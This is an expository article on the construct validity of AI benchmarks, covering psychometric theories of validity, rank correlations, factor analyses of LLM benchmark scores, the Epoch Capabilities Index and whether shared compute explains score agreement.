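# Construct validity of AI capability benchmarks under future training

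## What does it mean for a benchmark to measure a capability?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers publish their models' scores, and readers take them as measures of capabilities such as reasoning or coding. But nobody can observe a capability directly, so inferring one from answers marked right or wrong requires justification. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They use *construct* for the unobservable property a test is meant to measure, and *construct validity* for the degree to which scores reflect that property.

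Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots, have made the problem pressing again. Developers can test one model on dozens of benchmarks, and models that do well on one usually do well on others. This agreement could come from a shared capability that the benchmarks measure, or from the way developers happened to build today's models. In the second case, there is little reason to expect the agreement to last, because developers keep changing their methods.

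### Score, construct and claim

GSM8K, a benchmark from 2021, consists of grade-school math word problems. A typical problem might ask how many rolls a baker has left after making 48, selling half in the morning and selling a third of the rest in the afternoon. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as a worked example and divides it into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon, the paper's word for the construct, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to write short answers to the problems. The metric is exact match, so only 16 counts as right for the baker problem.

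Suppose a model scores 90% on GSM8K. That score describes its answers to these questions on this run. People could use it to claim that the model can solve most grade-school word problems, that it reasons well about mathematics, or that it reasons well in general. Each claim is broader than the last but rests on the same evidence, so the benchmark can be valid for the first and not for the third. Bean and colleagues find GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, but want more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning". They also note that a correct answer requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer may come from a failure in any of the three.

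### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. A reliable benchmark gives a model about the same score when someone runs it again, or swaps its questions for others drawn in the same way. Classical test theory, an early statistical account of testing, treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and random error E. Across a group of test-takers,

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X),

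which is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error. Some of that error is easy to work out. A model that answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, from the choice of questions alone. A one-point lead over a rival means little by itself.

The term "true score" is misleading because it means only the average score a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the same test. In his dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, the psychometrician Denny Borsboom concludes that every test measures its own true score perfectly, whatever the test is about. High reliability therefore does not show whether a test is valid.

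A bathroom scale is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of height. It gives nearly the same reading each time the same person steps on it. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, as Borsboom notes, so the readings even rank people by height fairly well. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.) But the scale fails as a measure of height as soon as weight changes for a reason unconnected with height. If everyone lost weight on a diet, for example, the readings would fall although nobody's height had changed.

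### Three accounts of construct validity

If a strong correlation is not enough, something else has to make a test valid. Psychologists have given three main answers.

The oldest account is from Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They held that defining a construct means stating the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws relate constructs to one another, and others relate constructs to things people can observe. They called this set of laws a nomological network. Interpreting a test's scores as a measure of a construct is justified when the scores behave as the network predicts.

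"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a questionnaire that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the questionnaire is used only to predict sweating, that correlation is enough to show how well it does so. But if an investigator claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, they need more evidence to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. In the example, the questionnaire also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make the ambition explanation implausible.

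Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough bounds on validity. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, assuming a linear relation. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. Together, these estimates put that share between 36% and 84%. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists make such estimates, and concludes that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. Benchmark researchers can borrow psychology's standards for validation, but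 many of psychology's own measures have not been shown to meet them.

Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, moved validity from the test to its interpretation. For Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, validity is an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support what people conclude from a score and do with it. The supporting evidence comes under six headings:

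- content: whether the tasks are relevant to the construct and represent it;
- substance: whether test-takers use the processes that the theory supposes;
- structure: whether the scoring fits the structure of the construct;
- generalizability: whether the interpretation carries over to other tasks, groups and settings;
- external relations: how the scores relate to other measures;
- consequences: what follows from using the test.

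The same paper describes two ways a test can go wrong. It may leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). Familiar material can cause the second problem, as when some pupils score too high on a reading test because they already know the passage. For Messick, how far a score keeps its meaning across groups and contexts is always an open empirical question, so validation never finishes.

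*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Correlation is not enough, because it has no direction, while measurement requires the attribute to affect the instrument. Borsboom's dissertation gives an example in which even a perfect correlation fails. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, since both depend on the size of the discharge and its distance. A sound meter still does not measure brightness, because changes in brightness do not affect the meter. The correlation also lasts only as long as the shared cause drives both. Scores on two benchmarks can likewise correlate because of a shared cause, and the correlation can break when that cause no longer drives both.

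The causal account requires only that differences in reasoning between models produce differences in score. Reasoning need not be located somewhere inside the model, and other factors can affect the score too. Suppose GSM8K scores rise both with reasoning and with having seen similar problems. The benchmark then passes the causal test, yet a higher score could still come entirely from familiarity. The account therefore needs Messick's notion of irrelevant variance to address such cases.

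Researchers disagree about which account suits LLMs. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sides with Cronbach and Meehl. Freiesleben argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that people associate with reasoning. Researchers who look for mechanisms inside models have mostly found narrow ones, such as those for addition or for a particular landmark. Messick's approach avoids this difficulty but does little to clarify what "reasoning" means. A nomological network does help clarify it, and Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism and has known relations to memory and processing speed.

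Borsboom had already objected that psychology's networks are too loose to identify a specific attribute. "Whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime" fits intelligence, but it also fits many other things. Freiesleben answers that this looseness is a practical problem, because psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit many tests, while it is easy to add a task for the same LLMs. This is a fair reply, but a dense network of correlations among current models still describes only those models, and a thousand more tasks will not reveal which correlations would survive a new way of training. Finding out requires changing the training and seeing which correlations hold, so the causal account is stronger on this point, even if its metaphysics is hard to accept.

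### Kinds of evidence

In practice, researchers who hold any of the three views collect much the same evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, describes the standard kinds of evidence, which are easiest to see on a mathematics benchmark.

Content evidence concerns how well a benchmark's questions cover the construct. If the construct is mathematical reasoning, the questions should sample all of it, not just the parts that are easy to collect. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the scores may be weak evidence of how well a model handles problems with awkward numbers.

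Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct. For example, models that do well on GSM8K should also do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning. When they don't, as Cronbach and Meehl pointed out, researchers cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the fault is in the first test, the second test or the idea of the construct. When there are many tests, researchers often use factor analysis to look for a few unobserved variables that could explain the correlations between scores.

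Discriminant evidence shows that tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same construct. If GSM8K scores tracked scores on a history quiz as closely as they tracked scores on other mathematics tests, it would be hard to argue that GSM8K measures mathematics in particular.

Predictive evidence shows whether a higher score forecasts better performance at something people care about outside the test, such as checking invoices or tutoring a child. Using this evidence does not at first require a construct. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks as long as the block test predicts something useful. But when someone needs a forecast for a situation where nobody has yet checked the correlation, such as a model trained by a new method, the forecast has to rest on an idea of what the test measures.

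### How models are trained

Modern LLMs go through several kinds of training, and each can raise a benchmark score by a different route.

*Pretraining* comes first and usually uses the most data. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the model better at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text. Anything in that text can shape the resulting model, including mathematics textbooks and sometimes the benchmark's own questions.

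*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer might train the model on several thousand math word problems with worked solutions, which makes it more likely to answer in that style.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own attempts instead of copying example answers. A scoring rule rewards some of the attempts, and training makes similar ones more likely. In mathematics, the rule can be as simple as checking the final number.

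Educational testers would call all three coaching. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen that applies almost unchanged to benchmarks. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their intellectual work in school, the result is what a valid test should produce, but if only the scores rise, the test has poor validity. A rise in a GSM8K score could be either case, and telling which requires checking performance on other tasks.

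### Reading a rank correlation

Much of the evidence on benchmark agreement consists of rank correlations, which compare the order of models on two tests and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. Here are invented scores for five models on two mathematics benchmarks, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 (1) | 88 (1) |
| B | 85 (2) | 74 (3) |
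| C | 81 (3) | 79 (2) |
| D | 60 (4) | 41 (5) |
| E | 55 (5) | 47 (4) |

Spearman's rho is based on the difference d between each model's two ranks. Here the absolute differences are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. With n models, rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's tau is based on pairs of models, and five models make ten pairs. The benchmarks order eight pairs the same way and two in opposite ways (B with C, and D with E), so tau = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both statistics run from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for an identical order, but they can differ a good deal on the same data, so a rho from one paper is not comparable with a tau from another.

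With only the three strongest models, rho drops to 0.5 and tau to 0.33, though neither benchmark has changed. Much of the original agreement came from the wide gap between the top three and the bottom two, which almost any test would detect.

Alternatively, suppose we keep all five models and add a sixth, F, whose developer trained it on questions in the style of the first benchmark. F ranks first on that benchmark with a score of 95 and last on the second with a score of 40. Rho over the six models is 0.03.

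A correlation between tests depends on the set of models used to calculate it. Borsboom illustrates this with a meter stick and a batch of rods all of the same length. The correlation between reading and length in that batch is zero because nothing varies, yet the stick measures length as well as ever. A more worrying case for benchmarks is that a correlation can be high in one set of models even though the tests have little in common that would persist if the set changed. To compare model F fairly with the others, a user needs what psychometricians call measurement invariance, which means that equally able models get the same expected score however developers trained them. Correlations across the first five models could not have established this.

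### What benchmark authors do about validity

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attack on broad claims from benchmarks. Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks that claim to test "general" ability to the museum in a Sesame Street book, from which the paper takes its title. The museum claims to hold everything in the world, but its rooms follow no scheme (one is for carrots, another for tall things), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that a dataset cannot stand for vision or language as a whole, because any dataset is finite and comes from a particular context.

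Shared tests scored by a common evaluator spread through AI in the 1980s, with support from the US defense research agency DARPA, for speech recognition and machine translation. These were practical jobs, so researchers could check a test by asking whether it resembled the job. Raji and colleagues contrast this with two later benchmarks: ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks whose creators offered it as an evaluation of general language understanding. They argue that if these benchmarks tested general abilities, their tasks should follow from some theory of those abilities. Instead, they find that the tasks seem to have been collected because they were easy to get.

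This criticism of the content evidence is hard to answer, but it establishes less about the scores themselves. Scores on a haphazard set of tasks could still reflect some broad ability that the models share, much as a haphazard set of school exams picks out strong pupils. Whether they do is an empirical question, and knowing how the tasks were assembled isn't enough to answer it.

To estimate how common these faults are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a small language model, GPT-4o mini, left 522. A team of 29 experts read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 papers, and their average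 agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are best taken as approximate. The study excludes benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. In 61.2% of cases, the phenomenon combined several abilities. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Convenience sampling (using whatever data is at hand) was the only source of questions in 12.3% and one of several methods in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, so many published leads may be of the one-point kind discussed above.

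Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark measures what they say it does. The bar was low, because using realistic tasks counted as evidence, and so did stating that the design captures users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, a necessary first step toward convergent evidence.

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations to authors:

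- define the phenomenon;
- measure it and nothing else;
- build a representative set of tasks;
- admit the limits of reused data;
- prepare for contamination (the benchmark's own questions turning up in training data);
- use statistics to compare models;
- analyze the errors;
- argue openly for the benchmark's validity.

Benchmark authors can do nearly all of this before or at release. The advice on contamination also covers what happens later, with a warning that once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers keep the techniques that do well on it, and methods drift toward that task even if no model ever sees a test question. Holding back some questions guards against leaks but does much less against this drift, since the hidden questions are of the same kind as the public ones.

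## How strongly do benchmark scores agree across models?

Researchers who study agreement between benchmarks start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They can compare the columns two at a time, using rank correlations like those above, but 40 benchmarks make 780 pairs. Principal component analysis and factor analysis instead summarize the whole table with a few numbers per model. Most of the evidence for a general factor, a single unobserved variable on which nearly all benchmarks depend, comes from these two methods.

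### How the two methods work

Both methods usually start by rescaling each column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. Three benchmarks then have a total variance of 3.

The first principal component in principal component analysis (PCA) is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the variance could be increased just by making the weights larger. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components, and together the components account for all the variance. A component's variance is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalue divided by the total variance is the share that the component "explains".

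Factor analysis begins with an assumption about where scores come from. With one factor, a model's rescaled score on a benchmark is

score = loading × factor + specific part + error.

The factor is latent, meaning nobody observes it directly, and has one value for each model. Each benchmark has a loading, which measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The specific part is any lasting advantage the model has on this benchmark alone, such as practice with its format, and the error is luck. With only one score per model on each benchmark, analysts can't separate the specific part from the error, so they combine them as the benchmark's uniqueness.

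The specific parts and errors of different benchmarks are assumed to be unrelated. Two benchmarks can then correlate only through the factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. That is enough to work a small example by hand. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report the correlations between 12 tests across 591 models, including these three:

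| | GSM8K | Math knowledge | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Math knowledge | 0.80 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Winogrande | 0.69 | 0.73 | 1 |

The math knowledge test has questions on statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics. On Winogrande, a model picks which of two words completes a sentence.

If a, b and c are the loadings of GSM8K, math knowledge and Winogrande, then ab = 0.80, ac = 0.69 and bc = 0.73. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.80 × 0.69 / 0.73 = 0.76, so GSM8K has a loading of 0.87. The same steps give 0.92 for math knowledge and 0.79 for Winogrande. The square of a loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that comes from the factor, here 76%, 85% and 63%, with an average of 74%.

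Equal weights are a good first guess for PCA. The plain sum of the three columns has a variance of 3 + 2 × (0.80 + 0.69 + 0.73) = 7.44. PCA requires the squared weights to add up to 1, so each equal weight is 1/√3 and the variance becomes 7.44/3 = 2.48, or 83% of the total. The best weights (0.58, 0.59 and 0.56) barely improve on this, so the first component is almost the same as the average score.

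PCA gives a higher figure than factor analysis (83% against 74%) because a principal component includes some of the variance unique to each benchmark, while a common factor includes only the variance the benchmarks share.

Testing the one-factor assumption takes at least four benchmarks, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. HellaSwag, on which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, can serve as the fourth. It correlates 0.58 with GSM8K and 0.61 with math knowledge, and both figures imply a loading of about 0.66. Since Winogrande's loading is 0.79, a single factor would give a correlation of about 0.66 × 0.79 = 0.52 between HellaSwag and Winogrande, but the actual correlation is 0.95. The two benchmarks therefore share something that the factor leaves out, which could be an ability or just a similar format.

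### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply factor analysis to LLMs. It covered 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a large public suite of benchmarks, and found a mean correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Based on the tasks that loaded on each factor, the paper interpreted them as comprehension (33%), language modeling, which means predicting the next word of a text (31%), and reasoning (17%). The three-factor model fit poorly, reaching 0.70 on a standard index where analysts usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which handles small samples better, produced much the same three groups.

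Eight of the 29 models had been instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned to follow instructions and answer questions. Instruction tuning correlated 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language modeling factor. The two factors therefore probably separated partly because developers had trained the models differently, and a sample without those eight might have shown fewer factors.

Ilić and Gignac used far more models. They started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. All the correlations between their 12 tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73, whereas human cognitive tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A single factor did not fit the data well, for reasons like the HellaSwag mismatch. The version that fit had a general factor, a weaker factor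 for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests, including one between HellaSwag and Winogrande. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human studies.

Some of that strength comes from the tests. Nine of the 12 are pieces of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their set is narrower than a full human test battery and has no spatial tests, for example. They also note that many LLM tests are long and very reliable, so random error weakens the correlations less. For some tests, they dropped questions that did not correlate positively with the rest, which would tend to raise reliability further.

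In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied PCA to the standard benchmark scores of 77 pretrained models that had not been instruction-tuned. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was close to an average of all the scores, the second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. They warn that such results depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are included.

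### More recent models

The models in those studies are well out of date. The research group Epoch AI has since calculated Spearman correlations between 15 benchmarks, using models released as late as 2025, and sorted the benchmarks by hand into math, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Benchmarks in the same category agree only slightly more, though some difference is expected if the categories are meaningful.

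These medians are based on little data, since some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rho of 0.8 or more about one time in 15.

Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks whose models span many years tend to correlate more highly. METR Time Horizons, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. The invented scores above showed the same effect.

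Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, with scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. This is about as strong as any general factor in this literature, but it still leaves about 40% of the variance unexplained in a benchmark with a loading near 0.76.

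The first component is weaker in a more varied set of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, reports a PCA on benchmarks that included computer use, video and games as well as math and coding. The first component captured about half of the variance, with missing scores filled in from similar models. A second, borderline component was high for models that did well on agentic tasks (multi-step work with software tools) but badly on vision and advanced math. The models that ranked highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title.

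### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers rarely test a model on every benchmark, and a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its method for comparing models despite these problems is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index.

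The method comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that educational testers use to predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. Between an ECI of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08).

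Because capability and difficulty share one scale, a model tested on two benchmarks can be used to compare models that were tested on only one or the other. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and the model tested on both scores 90% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. By the formula, its capability is about 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 8 below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are about 30 points apart. If model A scored 70% on the easy benchmark, its capability is about 8 points above that benchmark's difficulty. If model B scored 40% on the hard benchmark, its capability is about 4 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty, which is about 26 above the easy one's and 18 above A's capability.

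Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would change no expected score. Epoch AI fixes the zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The ECI assumes a single dimension, so its existence isn't evidence for one. Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully captures what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. Better evidence comes from how closely the formula reproduces benchmark scores. It accounts for 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures are somewhat inflated because the formula was fitted to the same scores. The errors follow a pattern. Claude models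 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* on the index that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

### Why researchers count different numbers of factors

Not all factor analyses find one dominant factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. By contrast, *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) found a single factor across eight kinds of task in Danish. Here are the factor analyses in order of how many benchmarks or tasks they covered.

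| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Rule for counting | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 (a weaker second added later) |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% threshold | 8 |

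The rules differ in how strict they are. Under the Kaiser rule, researchers keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. This rule makes no allowance for chance, so a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns would yield well over a dozen such factors. In parallel analysis, researchers generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep only the factors that are larger than their random counterparts. Ilić and Gignac note that even this method gets the number of factors wrong about a quarter of the time. With the Hull method, researchers weigh goodness of fit against the number of factors. With a variance threshold, they add factors until these together explain a chosen share of the variance.

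Two rules for choosing how many factors to keep can give different answers even in the three-benchmark example. The first eigenvalue is 2.48 and the other two add up to 0.52, so the Kaiser rule keeps one factor. But the first component explains only 83% of the variance, so an 85% threshold requires a second component.

The choice of benchmarks also matters, because it usually takes several similar benchmarks to reveal a factor separate from the general one, and a set of ten popular benchmarks may include only one or two of each kind. In the table above, the number of factors rises with the number of tasks, but the two studies with the most tasks also used different rules, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Unusual tests can also give quite different results from standard ones. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models an image version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test made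 of visual patterns, and the scores correlated only 0.09 with an average of standard benchmarks, though they tested at most ten models. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, as the *ADELE technical blog* points out, and AI may need a different set.

The factors a study finds also depend on its sample of models, because a factor can show up only if the models differ on it. If every developer put the same effort into math and coding, the two would look like one factor even if they were separate abilities. Ruan and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models, Maimon and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, and Burnell and colleagues included models with and without instruction tuning.

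The difference between one factor and eight is also smaller than it looks. Analysts can rotate a set of factors, describing the same correlations with different axes, without changing the fit. Maimon and colleagues use uncorrelated factors, which can spread a general factor across several narrower ones. Their eight factors also vary widely in strength. The highest task loading is 0.86 on the first factor but 0.38 on "social and ethical judgment", so the latter explains only 14% of the variance in its highest-loading task.

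Holm and colleagues report that one principal component explains 75% of the variance in their scores, and also that one factor explains 95%. A single factor cannot explain more of the total variance than the first principal component does, so the 95% is presumably a share of only the variance that the tasks have in common.

### What the agreement establishes

By itself, the agreement shows that one number summarizes these models well. Someone who knows a model's average score or its ECI can make a decent guess at how it will do on most standard benchmarks. A simple average can be enough. Maimon and colleagues compared 13 models' scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The average of the eight factor scores correlated 0.73 with the ratings, while a plain average of the task scores correlated about 0.86. *One Capability or Many?*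 (2026) examines how much a separate benchmark adds to such a number, using 421 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one number can summarize a model's scores across benchmarks. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, with larger and newer models tending to do better across the board, so the agreement between scores does not show which explanation is right. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models of the time were not exceptional at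 advanced math.

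## Could benchmarks agree without measuring the same capability?

Benchmarks could agree because they measure one shared ability (Epoch AI's "deep" world) or because developers improve many separate abilities at once (its "contingent" world). Separate abilities could also improve together because each benefits when a developer trains a larger model on more text, even if nobody targets any of them in particular.

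Psychologists have had a similar argument about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Some attribute the correlation to a single general intelligence. Others favor sampling theory, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes as the view that any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and that this overlap alone makes their scores correlate. Benchmarks overlap too, since nearly all require a model to read a question and follow instructions.

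AI testing has complications that human testing lacks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, build each model to improve on earlier ones, and work to raise scores on known benchmarks. Any of these practices could make scores rise together.

### A correlation produced by compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose that two skills, say coding and translation, each equal the logarithm of compute plus some noise:

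coding = log compute + noise 1

translation = log compute + noise 2

The noise stands for everything else that affects a skill, such as the choice of training text. The two noise terms are unrelated, and improving one skill has no effect on the other.

A correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. The skills have only log compute in common, so their covariance is the variance of log compute. Each skill's own variance is that amount plus the variance of its noise. Therefore

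correlation = Var(log compute) / (Var(log compute) + Var(noise)).

| Variance of log compute | Variance of noise | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0/1 = 0 |

In base-10 logarithms, a variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, so a model one standard deviation above the average has 100 times the typical compute. In the second row, such a model has 10 times the typical compute. In the third, all the models have the same compute and the correlation disappears, even though the skills and the tests are the same in every row.

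Factor analysis would not reveal the problem, because log compute would appear as a "general factor". With ten such skills and a compute variance of 4, every pair would correlate at 0.8. A single factor with loadings of 0.89 would reproduce all 45 correlations exactly, and the first principal component would explain 82% of the variance. That is a stronger result than most studies of real benchmarks have found.

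The example also suggests a test. Subtracting log compute from each skill leaves only noise, which is uncorrelated between skills. So if real benchmarks agree only because some models are bigger than others, their scores should no longer agree after controlling for model size.

### Taking size out of real scores

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) ran a version of this test. The data came from the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Kearns dropped 181 models with incomplete results, which left 4,395, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Each model had scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that earlier language models did poorly on. One task is to name the shape that a piece of drawing code produces,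 and another is to spot sarcasm.

The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve recalling details from a list, and the lowest, 0.11, was between a task about sports and a logic puzzle called "Web of lies".

For each task, Kearns then fitted a scaling law, which is a formula that predicts performance from the resources that went into a model. Here the only resource was parameter count. The formula has the same S-shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it starts from the score a model would get by guessing, such as 20% with five answer options:

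expected score = guess + (1 − guess) / (1 + e^(−slope × (log size − difficulty))).

Model size predicted scores on some tasks much better than on others, accounting for 52% of the variation on a task about humorous misspellings of names but only 12% on "Web of lies". Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size from its actual score, then correlated the differences between tasks. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

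So size, measured this way, accounts for about a quarter of the average correlation. The other three quarters need not come from a shared ability, because parameter count is only part of compute. Training compute is commonly approximated as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training text, so log compute is log parameters plus log tokens plus a constant. Suppose that in the example above, log parameters and log tokens are independent and each contributes half of the compute variance of 4. Removing the effect of parameter count leaves a variance of 2 from tokens and 1 from noise, so the correlation falls only from 0.8 to 2/3, or about 0.67, even though the skills share nothing except compute.

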